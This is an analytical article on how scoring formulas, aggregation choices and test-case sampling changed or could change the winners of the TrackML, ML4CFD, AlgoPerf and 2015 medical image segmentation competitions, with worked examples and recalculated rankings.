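The exception was at the top, where Emeliyanov's program was consistently more efficient than Gorbunov's, although their accuracies were almost identical. Emeliyanov's program found more of the particles but left more points off each track. Suppose there are 100 particles with equal weights. A program that finds 97 of them and collects 90 percent of the points of each has an accuracy of 87.3 percent. One that finds 92 and collects 95 percent has an accuracy of 87.4 percent, which is practically the same, but its efficiency is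 five percentage points lower.

If the organisers had put efficiency into the formula in place of accuracy, Emeliyanov might have won. Gorbunov's speed multiplied the score by 1.053 relative to Emeliyanov's, so with an efficiency of E for Gorbunov's program, Emeliyanov's would have needed a lead of more than

0.053 × (E − 0.5).

Amrouche and colleagues put efficiency a few percent below the accuracy score. If E was 90 percent, Emeliyanov needed a lead of 2.1 percentage points on the public times and 1.6 on the final ones. The paper shows the efficiencies as curves, with no overall figure for each program, so it is unclear whether his lead was that large. First place therefore depends on which of two reasonable measures is used. Physicists use efficiency more often, and a particle that the software misses is lost to the analysis, whereas a track with some points missing still gives a momentum,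 though a less precise one.

The dip in efficiency above 8 GeV was deeper than in the first phase. Amrouche and colleagues could not fully explain it, but they think it was most likely a side effect of making the programs faster, which the entrants did not notice because such particles are so rare. These particles interest physicists, but they accounted for at most about half a percent of the accuracy score. The winner could have ignored all of them and still raised its score if this had cut its running time by more than about 15 percent.

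The breakdown by direction showed a different kind of fault. Gorbunov's and Emeliyanov's programs both lost some particles on one side of the beam, where the angle around it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. The detector doesn't change there, so the loss came from how the programs handled the jump. Kunze's program had a similar gap at 0 degrees. A programmer could probably fix such a fault quickly after seeing the curve, but couldn't detect it from an average over all directions.

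The top three programs in the second phase were equally efficient however close a particle was to its neighbour, whereas every program in the first phase had lost efficiency on close pairs. The organisers did not examine false tracks in depth, reasoning that programs with high efficiency had few of them.

The accuracies from the two phases are not directly comparable, because the organisers removed some of the hardest particles from the calculation for the second phase. Gorbunov's 94.4 percent is therefore not necessarily better than the 92.1 percent that won the first phase. Rousseau describes the efficiencies as not quite as good as before, and sums up the entrants' approach as "do not spend time when not worth it", which the formula rewarded. The programs saved time by assuming that particles came from near the beam, and their efficiency fell quickly for those that started farther out.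 Those particles did not count towards the second-phase score, although in the first phase the organisers had given a special mention to the entry that was best at finding them.

### What the speed rule left out

The second-placed method from the first phase, by outrunner, used machine learning to predict which points belonged together. Amrouche and colleagues call it quite innovative, but it took a day per collision, 144 times the new phase's limit, and nobody adapted it. Even without the limit, it would have scored only about 0.03.

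A slow method may still contain a good idea, and its running time depends on the machines used. The organisers provided ordinary processors but not graphics chips, which run many machine-learning methods much faster. They chose this setup as a compromise between the computers physicists had and those they expected to have, and they did not want the contest to become one about parallel programming.

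They also tested speed at only one level of crowding. Rousseau raises the possibility that physicists had earlier dismissed methods that were slow on simple collisions but would have slowed down less than others as collisions became more crowded. Such a method would not have stood out in the throughput score either, because the score did not measure how running time grew with the number of particles.

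About 650 teams entered the first phase, but only seven got a score in the second. One of the seven made a single submission, identical to another entrant's first. The organisers had planned to close the contest in October 2018 but extended it by five months because so few people were taking part. Amrouche and colleagues blame several things besides the difficulty of the problem. CodaLab was less popular than Kaggle, where entrants collect points across contests. Many Kaggle users write in Python and thought they would need optimised C++. Submitting a program took more work than submitting a file of answers, and even getting a score above zero was hard. Entrants also could not see the error logs, because these might have leaked information about the test data.

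The organisers argue that the quality of the top three more than made up for the small field. All three programs achieved over 90 percent accuracy in less than the 10-second target, two of them in far less. But the contest was meant to bring in ideas from outside particle physics, and in that respect the result was disappointing. Gorbunov and Emeliyanov were physicists who had finished third and fourth in the first phase, and Kunze was a former physicist who built on that phase's winning program. The methods were also less varied than before. A ranking can only identify the best of the programs entered, and this phase had far fewer entries than the first.

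Gorbunov's program took 0.56 seconds on two cores, so it used up to 1.12 seconds of processor time, compared with about 10 seconds for the earlier software. That makes it roughly nine times faster per core. However, the contest's task was easier than the real one. Rousseau lists simplifications that include an idealised detector, a single type of collision and a rule that no two tracks could share a point.

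*GBTSv3 implementation in ACTS* (Preston, 2026) describes a program by Emeliyanov that finds the short starting pieces of tracks. Several of the candidate tracking systems for ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, now use it. On simulated collisions as crowded as those expected after the upgrade, the program took 50 milliseconds, compared with 226 for an alternative. The next step, following the tracks outward, took a third less time. Slides by Hasan, who first adapted the program for a shared software library called ACTS, cite Emeliyanov's talk about the TrackML entry. The runner-up's ideas were therefore useful in practice. This does not show that the ranking was wrong, since Emeliyanov already worked in the field, which must have made adoption easier.

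### ML4CFD: four goals in one total

ML4CFD, a newer contest that was part of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, combined more goals. The task was to predict the flow of air around the cross-section of a wing. Engineers calculate this with simulators such as OpenFOAM, which needed about 25 minutes for each case in the contest. They may want thousands of cases when looking for a good wing shape, so a program that gives nearly the same answer in seconds would be valuable. About 240 teams registered. They had 103 simulations to train on, and their programs had to predict the air's velocity, pressure and turbulence at every point around the wing.

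In the organisers' retrospective, Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*, give the total as a weighted sum of three categories. Machine-learning performance counts for 40 percent, physical consistency for 30 and unfamiliar conditions for 30. Speed makes up a quarter of both the first category and the last. Separating it out gives the real weights:

| Goal | Weight | How the organisers measured it |
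|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | errors in velocity, pressure and turbulence on 200 test cases |
| Speed-up | 17.5% | time relative to OpenFOAM |
| Physical consistency | 30% | lift and drag calculated from the predicted flow |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 22.5% | the same errors, lift and drag on 496 cases outside the training range |

The organisers scored speed by dividing the logarithm of a program's speed-up over OpenFOAM by the logarithm of 10,000. A program 10,000 times faster than OpenFOAM got full marks, and anything faster gained nothing more. Up to that limit, each doubling of speed was worth 1.3 points out of 100. On every other measure, a program got two points for a great result, one for an acceptable result and none for an unacceptable one. Raising one accuracy measure from acceptable to great added 3 points to the score out of 100, as much as making the program almost five times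 faster.

These steps discard a lot of information. Yagoubi and colleagues work through the score of a simple neural network from an earlier edition of the contest. Its error of 0.209 on one part of the velocity earned no points, because the limit for an acceptable result was 0.2. An error of 0.1996 on another part, in unfamiliar conditions, earned a point. A program could also halve an error and gain no points if the error stayed between the same two limits.

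### What the ML4CFD total hides

Each entry's points can be calculated from the published category scores. OpenFOAM is included for comparison. The organisers had used it to produce the correct answers, so its predictions were perfect by definition.

| | Speed-up | Accuracy (of 10) | Physical consistency (of 8) | Unfamiliar conditions (of 18) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | 1 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 82.5 |
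| MMGP | 163 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 84.7 |
| OB-GNN | 319 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 77.5 |
| MARIO | 617 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 71.2 |
| GeoMPNN | 513 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 50.6 |

The winner, MMGP, came from a team at the aerospace company Safran. It stretches every wing to a common shape, compresses the data and then uses a classical statistical method instead of a neural network. A slower variant of MMGP scored 80.5, but the organisers gave second prize to the next-ranked entry that used a different method.

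MMGP's total score was higher than the simulator's it was imitating, because it lost 7.5 points for less accurate predictions but gained 9.7 for speed. If the organisers had given speed 14 percent of the weight instead of 17.5, and kept the other weights in proportion, the two would have tied. In the published version of the retrospective, *ML4CFD Competition* (2025), Yagoubi and colleagues warn that the result does not mean MMGP could replace OpenFOAM, or that it was better overall even at this task.

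MMGP also won an earlier edition of the contest, with a total of 81.3, just below OpenFOAM's, and a speed-up of about 27. Judging by the scores, it earned the same number of points for its predictions both times, so the entire rise to 84.7 came from becoming six times faster.

The category scores can mislead as well. For unfamiliar conditions, MMGP's published score is 0.76, while OpenFOAM, the simulator that supplied the answers, gets 0.75 under the rules in *Evaluation*, a page by IRT SystemX, the institute that ran the contest. MMGP lost 3 of the 18 points in this category but made up for them with speed, which the category also counts. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean that it copes better with new conditions than the simulator.

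MARIO may have received only 6 of the 8 points for physical consistency because of a more serious weakness, its poor ranking of wings by drag. This ranking was one of the four measures in the category. When MARIO's developers tested their design on a similarly small training set, the rank correlation between predicted and true drag was only 0.10, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. In the contest, anything below 0.5 earned no points. MARIO did well on the other three measures in the developers' test, and the same results in the contest would give it exactly 6 points. Such a program would be almost no help to engineers who want the wing with the least drag, and Yagoubi and colleagues stress that a poor order can mislead designers even when the errors are small. Yet MARIO lost at most 7.5 points out of 100 in this category because of it.

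Some entrants objected to how the organisers measured speed. The organisers had added the time needed to evaluate the predictions to both sides of the comparison:

speed-up = (simulator time + evaluation time) / (prediction time + evaluation time).

As a program gets faster, the evaluation time, which it can't reduce, makes up a larger share of the denominator. OB-GNN's developers report that it needs 0.22 seconds per case, which would make it about 7,000 times faster than OpenFOAM, but the contest credited it with a speedup of 319. The organisers defend their formula by pointing out that engineers also have work to do before and after a simulation, which a faster program does not shorten. That is reasonable, but part of the evaluation consisted of comparing predictions with the correct answers, which an engineer designing a new wing does not have. The organisers found that leaving out the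 evaluation time did not change the final ranking.

They also ran every entry seven times and applied statistical tests to check that random variation had not distorted the ranking. However, the test cases came from a public data set, so entrants could have fitted their programs to them. Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend hidden data for future contests.

The total also left out the time needed to prepare a program. Producing the 103 training simulations took about 43 hours, and the rules allowed up to 48 hours of training. A program that trained for the full 48 hours would start to save time only after about 219 new cases. MMGP trained in less than 10 minutes, without a graphics chip, and would break even after about 104. That is an advantage for a company with a modest number of designs to test, but it added nothing to MMGP's score.

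### Publishing the Pareto front

Organisers can avoid choosing an exchange rate between accuracy and speed by publishing the Pareto front, which leaves out any entry that another entry at least equals on both measures and beats on one. Someone who cares only about accuracy and speed has no reason to use an entry that is off the front. The winner under any formula that always rewards higher accuracy and shorter times will be on the front, so the choice of formula only affects which of those entries comes first.

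On the final TrackML figures, only two programs are on the front. Gorbunov's was faster, Emeliyanov's was slightly more accurate, and both were faster and more accurate than the other five. Replacing accuracy with efficiency would leave the same two on the front. From the front alone, a reader could identify the two leading programs and choose between them according to whether saving 0.4 seconds per collision mattered more than finding additional particles.

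For ML4CFD, the scores for accuracy, physical consistency and performance in unfamiliar conditions can be combined, using their official weights, into one measure of quality and compared with speed. Of the five rows in the results table, OpenFOAM, MMGP, OB-GNN and MARIO are on the Pareto front. GeoMPNN is not, because MARIO was both faster and better. Among the contest entries, MMGP ranks first until speed carries about 57 percent of the weight, and MARIO ranks first beyond that. MMGP's win over the other entries was far more secure than its win over OpenFOAM. OB-GNN narrowly misses first place at every weight, but it would suit an engineer who needed more speed than MMGP offered and better predictions than MARIO's.

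Some organisers already report results this way. *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024) describes a contest on simulating how particles deposit energy in a detector, and plots the quality of the simulated data against both generation speed and model size. One group of entries combined good quality with long generation times, and a reader can see how much lower the faster entries scored on quality.

A front also has drawbacks. It doesn't determine who should get the prize, and an entry can earn a place on it just by being the fastest, even if its predictions are useless, so organisers still need a minimum accuracy like TrackML's 50 percent. When accuracies are nearly equal, as they were for Gorbunov and Emeliyanov, chance can put an entry on the front or keep it off. The front also becomes less selective with every added measure. If ten entries have unrelated results on each measure, an average of about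 three will be on the front with two measures, and about five with three.

Organisers who need a single winner can also set a minimum accuracy and rank the entries that reach it by time alone, which is close to what AlgoPerf does for training neural networks. The choice of minimum can change the winner. In TrackML, a minimum of 90 percent would have left the top three in the same order. A minimum between the two leaders' final accuracies, 94.3 percent for Gorbunov and 94.4 percent for Emeliyanov, would have disqualified Gorbunov and made Emeliyanov the winner.

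## AlgoPerf: training speed scored across eight tasks

AlgoPerf, a contest for methods of training neural networks, scores them only on how long they take to reach a fixed accuracy target, so the organisers did not have to weigh accuracy against speed as TrackML's formula does. They did have to decide how to combine running times from eight tasks, some of which take ten times as long as others. They published all the times, so anyone can recalculate the ranking under different rules.

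### What the entrants had to speed up

A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training algorithm changes in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm processes a batch of examples, computes which changes would reduce the network's errors, and sets the size of those changes. Many popular algorithms are variants of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter separately.

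*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) proposed the contest because researchers could not tell which algorithm was best. It cites a list of well over a hundred, most less than seven years old. The main evidence for a new algorithm usually comes from its inventors' own paper, and they also choose what to compare it with.

Training speed is hard to compare because one algorithm may be ahead after an hour and another after ten. The organisers therefore set a target for each task, which the network has to reach on examples it was not trained on. An entry gets no extra credit for exceeding the target and no credit for narrowly missing it.

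| Task | Network | Target | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | DLRMsmall | loss of 0.124 | 2.1 hours |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | structural similarity of 0.724 | 2.5 hours |
| Classifying images | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 17.5 hours |
| Classifying images | ViT | 22.7% errors | 21.5 hours |
| Transcribing speech | Conformer | 8.6% word errors | 17.0 hours |
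| Transcribing speech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% word errors | 15.4 hours |
| Predicting properties of molecules | GNN | mean average precision of 0.281 | 5.1 hours |
| Translating text | Transformer | BLEU score of 30.8 | 13.4 hours |

MLCommons, which organised the contest, ran every entry itself on identical machines with eight graphics chips, according to its results page, *AlgoPerf*. Entrants could not change the networks and had to use the same algorithm for every task, adjusting only the number of examples per batch.

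### Tuning rules and surprise variants

Training algorithms have settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of the steps. Good values differ from task to task, and finding them can take far longer than the final training run, so the organisers held two competitions.

Under the external tuning rules, the organisers tried five settings per task and counted only the fastest. They did this five times with different random starting points and took the median, so an entry had to reach the target in at least three of the five rounds. Under the self-tuning rules, an entry had one machine and any time spent on tuning counted as training time, but the time limits were three times as long.

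The organisers also wanted to discourage algorithms that worked only on the eight published tasks. After the entries were final, they drew six variants of the tasks at random from a list of 24. One variant, for example, used a different kind of normalisation layer in the speech network. Results on these held-out variants added nothing to the score, but an entry could lose its result on the original task by failing the variant or by taking more than four times as long on it as the fastest valid entry.

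### From running times to a score

For each task, let r be an entry's time divided by the fastest valid time of any entry. The entry's performance profile, ρ(τ), is the share of tasks on which r is at most τ. At τ = 1 this is the share of tasks on which the entry was fastest, and at τ = 2 it is the share that it finished within twice the fastest time. The score is the area under the profile from 1 to 4, divided by 3 so that the maximum is 1:

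score = (1/3) × ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ.

A task finished at ratio r raises the profile by one eighth from τ = r onwards. It therefore adds one eighth of

(4 − r)/3

to the score, and a failed task adds nothing. So the score is simply the arithmetic mean of eight task scores, each of which falls in a straight line from 1 for the fastest entry to 0 for one that takes four times as long.

The winner under the external tuning rules was Distributed Shampoo, and its score follows from the published times, which are given here as percentages of the time limit:

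| Task | Fastest entry | Distributed Shampoo | r | (4 − r)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 65% | 65% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MRI scans | 13% | 15% | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Images, ResNet-50 | 97% | target missed | – | 0 |
| Images, ViT | 43% | 43% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Speech, Conformer | 71% | 78% | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 57% | 62% | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Molecules | 12% | 18% | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Translation | 33% | 80% | 2.42 | 0.53 |
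| Mean | | | | 0.78 |

The formula penalizes failure heavily. An entry that is fastest on seven tasks and fails the eighth scores 0.875, the same as one that finishes all eight but takes 37.5 percent longer than the fastest entry on each. The size of this penalty depends on the upper limit of 4. A limit just above 1 would make the score little more than a count of first places, and a very high limit would bring it close to the share of tasks finished.

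### Reliability before speed

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 submissions from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, entered by a team from Meta, won the external tuning competition with a score of 0.7784. Adam treats each parameter separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for how parameters interact, which requires more calculation at each step. Schedule Free AdamW, a version of Adam without a planned schedule for lowering the learning rate, came second with 0.7077, and Generalized Adam came third with 0.6383. Five entries beat the organisers' baseline, another version of Adam, which scored 0.5707.

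Distributed Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and five entries were fastest on at least one. Distributed Shampoo won because it had a valid result on seven tasks, more than any other entry. The next five on the leaderboard, including the baseline, had six each, followed by one with five, three with four and one with none. Speed decided the order only among entries with the same number of valid results.

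Kasimbeg and colleagues also calculated each entry's geometric mean training time relative to the baseline. Distributed Shampoo was still first by this measure, with 27.9 percent less training time than the baseline, and Schedule Free AdamW was second, with 26.6 percent less. CASPR Adaptive came third, with 24.3 percent less, although it had valid results on only four tasks and finished eighth in the contest.

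CASPR Adaptive did so well on this measure because the organisers assumed that any entry that missed a target would have reached it just after the time limit. On the advert task, CASPR Adaptive crashed before producing any result. The baseline had used 94 percent of the allowed time, so the crash counted as only about 6 percent slower than the baseline. The official way of scoring such failures is more sensible for someone who needs an algorithm that works on a new problem.

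The official score can still give no credit for near misses. Only Generalized Adam reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, with 3 percent of the time left, and it got a full point for that task. Distributed Shampoo, the baseline and another entry each reached the target at least once, but in fewer than three of the five rounds, so they got no points for it. Without ResNet-50, Generalized Adam would have dropped from third place to sixth.

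A version of Schedule Free AdamW with a single setting for all tasks won the self-tuning competition with 0.8542, well ahead of the next entry at 0.3308. The baseline scored 0.8194. The winner would have come eighth under the external tuning rules, but it was about 10 percent faster than the external tuning baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, even though that baseline had five attempts at each task.

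### Would another entry have won?

Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the external tuning ranking under several other rules. The table shows what happened to the top two, with one further case worked out from the published times:

| Rule | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule Free AdamW | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 0.778 | 0.708 | Distributed Shampoo |
| No held-out variants | 0.778 | 0.774 | Distributed Shampoo |
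| No molecule task | 0.77 | 0.81 | Schedule Free AdamW |
| Three-task qualification set | 0.785 | 0.842 | Schedule Free AdamW |
| CASPR Adaptive not entered | 0.80 | 0.81 | Schedule Free AdamW |

The organisers tested rank stability by dropping one task at a time. Distributed Shampoo stayed first in seven of the eight cases, losing only without the molecule task. Its lead shrank to 0.02 without the Conformer speech task, because Generalized Adam had no valid result on that task. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the results are robust to the exact choice of tasks. This is fair for the top two as a pair, since they kept the first two places in all but one case, but less convincing for the winner.

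The qualification set consists of the advert, translation and molecule tasks, without variants. The organisers originally planned to use it to screen entries with less computing time before running all eight tasks. It identified most of the weak entries, but it ranked Schedule Free AdamW first. With only three tasks, translation counts for a third of the score, and Distributed Shampoo took more than twice as long on it as Schedule Free AdamW did.

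Ignoring the held-out variants swapped only seventh and eighth place. The organisers took this as a sign that the variants had little effect, but the variants accounted for nearly all of the winner's lead. Schedule Free AdamW reached the target on both the molecule task and its variant, but was too slow on the variant for its molecule result to count. Restoring that result cuts the winner's lead from 0.071 to 0.004.

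The organisers also varied the upper limit of τ between 1.5 and 4, and the order of most entries hardly changed. By the published times, Distributed Shampoo would also have won with a limit of 1.5, 2 or 3. The organisers did not try a limit above 4. At 6, Schedule Free AdamW's time on the molecule variant would have been valid again, and the two algorithms would have practically tied, at about 0.82 and 0.81.

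### How the eighth-placed entry decided the winner

All eleven entries on the external tuning leaderboard, including the baseline, reached the molecule target within the time limit, but only three got any credit for it. CASPR Adaptive needed 12 percent of the time limit on both the task and its variant, so any entry that took more than four times as long, or 48 percent, on either counted as a failure. Schedule Free AdamW took 29 percent on the task but 61 percent on the variant, so it got no credit.

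If CASPR Adaptive had not entered, Distributed Shampoo would have been the fastest on both. Its 19 percent on the variant would have allowed other entries up to 76 percent, so Schedule Free AdamW would have kept its result. Both leaders' scores would have risen, but Schedule Free AdamW's would have risen much more, putting it ahead by about 0.807 to 0.799. CASPR Adaptive, which came eighth, therefore decided which of the two leaders won, though it had no effect on how fast either one trained a network.

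CASPR Adaptive's speed affected other entries in the same way. The rule on held-out variants cancelled seven results in the external tuning competition. Six belonged to entries that reached the variant's target but took more than four times as long as CASPR Adaptive. The rule was meant to catch algorithms that stopped working when a task changed slightly, but it cancelled only one result for that reason, CASPR Adaptive's own translation result, after the algorithm crashed on the variant.

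Comparing entries with the fastest one makes sense when nobody knows how fast training could be. But organisers could instead divide by the baseline's time, which no entrant can change. They could also keep scoring against the fastest entry and use the fixed time limit to decide whether a result is valid. This would have prevented the abrupt loss of a whole task, though a faster new entry could still change the scores.

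A losing entry can also change the result under mean rank, and a team could exploit this by entering copies of its own program. Suppose program A beats program B on two of three measures and wins with a mean rank of 1.33 against 1.67. If B's team also enters two slightly weaker copies that still beat A on the third measure, A drops to fourth place there. Its mean rank rises to 2.00, and B wins. Win rates have the same weakness. A copy would make no difference in AlgoPerf because it would not change the fastest time.

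The organisers of ToothFairy2, a 2024 contest on labelling 42 structures in dental scans, found suspected copies among the entries. Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Structure Segmentation in CBCT Volumes* that 26 teams took part. The organisers combined ranks across several targets and counted only each team's latest submission. Some accounts had identical scores on many structures and scans, which independently trained programs would be unlikely to produce. In a passage quoted in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, the organisers explain that they contacted the account holders, got no reply and removed the duplicates before calculating the final ranking. They also plan to check in future how the ranking changes when they leave out one entry at a time. In AlgoPerf, that check would have revealed CASPR Adaptive's effect on the ranking.

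### The 2026 round

After the first contest, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the held-out variants, which had taken a lot of computing time and work, and adding one or two ordinary tasks instead. They also suggested shorter time limits and three repetitions instead of five. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) presents the next set of results, which covers only the self-tuning rules. It adds a ninth task, training a small language model, and uses newer graphics chips. The self-tuning time limits are now one and a half times the external ones.

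An updated version of Schedule Free AdamW came first among 13 entries, with a score of 0.568. It reached six of the nine targets and was fastest on two. The original version came third. No entry reached the ResNet-50 target, so that task did not affect the ranking, but it lowered the highest possible score to 0.89.

Ranking the entries by training steps instead of time made little difference. The top four stayed in the same order, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.91. This comparison probably understates the difference, because entries that ran out of time still counted as failures even if they might have needed few steps.

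The choice of target mattered much more. When the organisers made every target 10 percent easier, the winner fell to third place and the entry in twelfth place rose to second. Kendall's tau between the official and relaxed rankings is only 0.36. Part of the reason is that a 10 percent easier target saves far more time on some tasks than on others. A version of Adam reached the easier target in about 5 percent of its official time on the advert task, but in about 75 percent on the language model. The relaxed ranking is therefore no better than the official one, but it shows that many entries had narrowly missed targets and that modestly different targets could have produced a different winner.

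The 2026 results also show how much an algorithm's rank can depend on its implementation. The new first-place program was written in PyTorch, one of two software frameworks that entrants could use. A version of the same algorithm in JAX, the other framework, came fifth and reached a partly different set of targets. On the DeepSpeech task, each training step took more than five times as long in JAX, where the organisers had switched off a faster component because of a bug. On the two image tasks, PyTorch was much slower, and the organisers were still looking for the cause.

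Second place was misleading in a different way. The entry was named after AdEMAMix, an algorithm that adds a long-term memory of earlier steps to Adam. The entry's settings built up this memory over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were designed for between 8,000 and 113,000. The memory therefore had almost no effect, and the entry behaved like a well-tuned version of Adam. Another AdEMAMix entry, in which the memory did work, came twelfth.

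The best algorithm also depends on how much tuning its user can do. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms and measured how many times faster than the time limit each one reached the target, averaged over the nine tasks. They estimated the finishing time of runs that had not reached the target. Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of parameters together, averaged 1.97 when they chose the best setting separately for each task, compared with 1.51 for NAdamW, a version of Adam. When they used a single setting for all tasks, NAdamW was slightly ahead, with 0.99 to Muon's 0.93. A company that trains the same kind of network repeatedly could reasonably choose Muon, while someone with a new problem and no time for tuning might do better with NAdamW.

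## Medical image segmentation: re-ranking the 2015 contests

Organisers of medical imaging contests, unlike AlgoPerf's, rarely published their detailed results, so researchers who wanted to check the rankings had to ask for the data. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) did this for *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, the journal version of *Is the winner really the best?*. They surveyed 150 contests and re-ranked the entries in 56 tasks from 2015 to see whether each task's winner would still have won with a different measure, formula, annotator or set of test cases.

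### Two ways to measure an outline

All 56 tasks involved segmentation, which means marking the part of a medical image that belongs to a particular structure, such as a tumour. In a three-dimensional scan, a program labels each voxel, the equivalent of a pixel, as inside or outside the structure. The organisers compare the result with a reference, usually drawn by a human annotator.

The Dice coefficient measures overlap. If A is the set of voxels that the program marked and B is the set in the reference, then

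Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The Dice score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If two sets have 1,000 voxels each and share 800, their Dice score is 0.80.

The Hausdorff distance measures the worst error in the outline. For each point on the program's outline, find the distance to the nearest point on the reference outline, and keep the largest of these distances, h(A, B). Then do the same in the other direction, because the program may have missed part of the structure. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two:

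H(A, B) = max{h(A, B), h(B, A)}.

A single stray speck can determine the maximum distance, so some organisers use the 95th percentile of the distances instead, a variant called HD95.

Hausdorff distance and HD95 can rank programs in opposite orders. Suppose one program follows a tumour's outline to within 2 mm but also marks a tiny speck 60 mm away, while another is 8 to 10 mm off all the way round. The second program has the better Hausdorff distance (10 mm against 60 mm), but the first has the better HD95 (2 mm or less against about 10 mm). A doctor who checks every result could quickly delete the speck, but an automatic system might count it as a second tumour.

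Organisers used Dice in 92 percent of the 383 segmentation tasks in the 2018 survey and some form of Hausdorff distance in 47 percent.

### Averaging before or after ranking

Averaging before ranking (aggregate-then-rank) and ranking before averaging (rank-then-aggregate) can produce different winners, as the Dice coefficients of two programs on five cases show:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean Dice | Mean rank |
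|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Program B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.8 |

B wins if the organisers average each program's scores across patients and then rank the programs, but A wins if they rank the programs on each patient first and then combine the ranks. A also wins, by 0.91 to 0.89, if they compare median scores instead of means. A is slightly better on most patients but fails badly on one. Which program is better depends on whether someone will notice and correct that failure.

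### Changing one choice at a time

Maier-Hein and colleagues wrote to the organisers of all 14 segmentation contests held in 2015, and 13 supplied results for every entry and test case, covering 124 tasks. The researchers left out 42 tasks with fewer than three entries, 25 with only one test case and one for which the Hausdorff distance was unsuitable. They started with the most common ranking method, which takes the mean of each entry's scores and then ranks the entries, and varied one choice at a time.

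Switching from Hausdorff distance to HD95 changed some rankings radically. In one task, the entry in tenth and last place moved to first. In some tasks, almost every team also changed places when the researchers used the median instead of the mean, or ranked before averaging.

Four tasks had reference segmentations from more than one annotator, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of annotators. The rankings differed in two of the 13 with Dice, six with Hausdorff distance and eight with HD95. In the worst case for Hausdorff distance, Kendall's tau was −0.02, so the two annotators' rankings were practically unrelated. The results show that the choice of annotator can change a ranking, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because ten of the 13 comparisons came from a single task with five annotators.

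Later research has found another source of disagreement, the software that computes the distances. Even the definition of HD95 varies. The formula in *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) pools the distances from both outlines before taking the percentile, whereas *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) takes a percentile in each direction and keeps the larger. Suppose each outline has 1,000 points, and 60 of the program's points are on a speck 80 mm from the other outline, while all other distances are at most 1 mm. The speck is 6 percent of the program's outline but only 3 percent of the pooled points, so HD95 is at most 1 mm if the distances are pooled and 80 mm if each direction is measured separately.

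Podobnik and Vrtovec compared their own software with two established tools on 80 pairs of tumour outlines from mammograms. With 1 mm pixels, both tools agreed with theirs to within 0.4 mm on the ordinary Hausdorff distance, but on HD95 one was off by as much as 85 mm. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024), a study of 11 tools, reports that researchers could obtain a statistically significant "improvement" on the same segmentations just by switching tools. Organisers therefore need to publish their scoring code as well as the name of the measure. In the 2018 survey, only 26 percent of tasks came with any information about the evaluation software.

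### Drawing the patients again

To find out how much the winner depended on the particular test cases, the researchers used the bootstrap. For a task with n test cases, it works like this:

1. Draw n cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Rank the entries on these n cases by the same rule as before.
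3. Record which entry came first.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the original winner won.

On average, a resample contains about 63 percent of the original cases. In the example with five cases, B has the higher mean Dice in every resample that includes case 5, and A leads in the rest. The chance of missing case 5 in five draws is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so B would stay first in about 67 percent of resamples.

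The original winner came first in every resample in only 21 percent of the 56 tasks (about twelve) with Dice, 11 percent (about six) with Hausdorff distance and 9 percent (about five) with HD95.

The researchers also tried a much smaller change, removing one test case at a time. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could move into first place, depending on which case was removed.

### Leaving out the hard cases

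Sometimes a team submits no result for a test case, perhaps because its program crashed. If the organisers rank the teams on each case first, they can put that team last on the case. If they average the scores first, they have to choose a score for the missing result, and several contests ignored missing results and averaged the rest. For 82 percent of the tasks in the survey, the organisers had not explained how they handled missing results.

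Ignoring missing results rewards a team for withholding its failures. If program A's team in the example had not submitted case 5, A's mean Dice would have risen from 0.80 to 0.915, and A would have beaten B.

Maier-Hein and colleagues tested this by deleting every result with a Dice score below 0.5 from one entry at a time. Of the 419 losing entries, 25 percent would have come first after this deletion. In 9 percent of the tasks, any losing team could have won this way. The researchers assume a team could recognise such poor results by eye without seeing the reference, which is plausible for many structures. They do not report that any team did it.

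Organisers can easily handle missing results for Dice by counting them as 0. The Hausdorff distance has no worst possible value, so organisers have to choose a penalty, such as the length of the image's diagonal, and publish it in advance.

### Why so few winners were secure

21 percent of winners were stable, but the other 79 percent were not necessarily wrong, because the test was severe. A winner had to come first in all 1,000 resamples to count as stable. An entry whose lead over the runner-up was just significant at the usual 5 percent level would lose about 25 resamples and count as unstable.

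In the study's median task, 15 percent of the losing entries came first in at least 1 percent of the resamples when ranked by Dice. The tasks had an average of seven or eight losing entries, so this is roughly one serious rival per task. In many contests, therefore, the test could not separate the winner from one or two other entries, and a hospital could have chosen any of them without losing much. But the range was wide, and in some tasks every entry had a chance of coming first.

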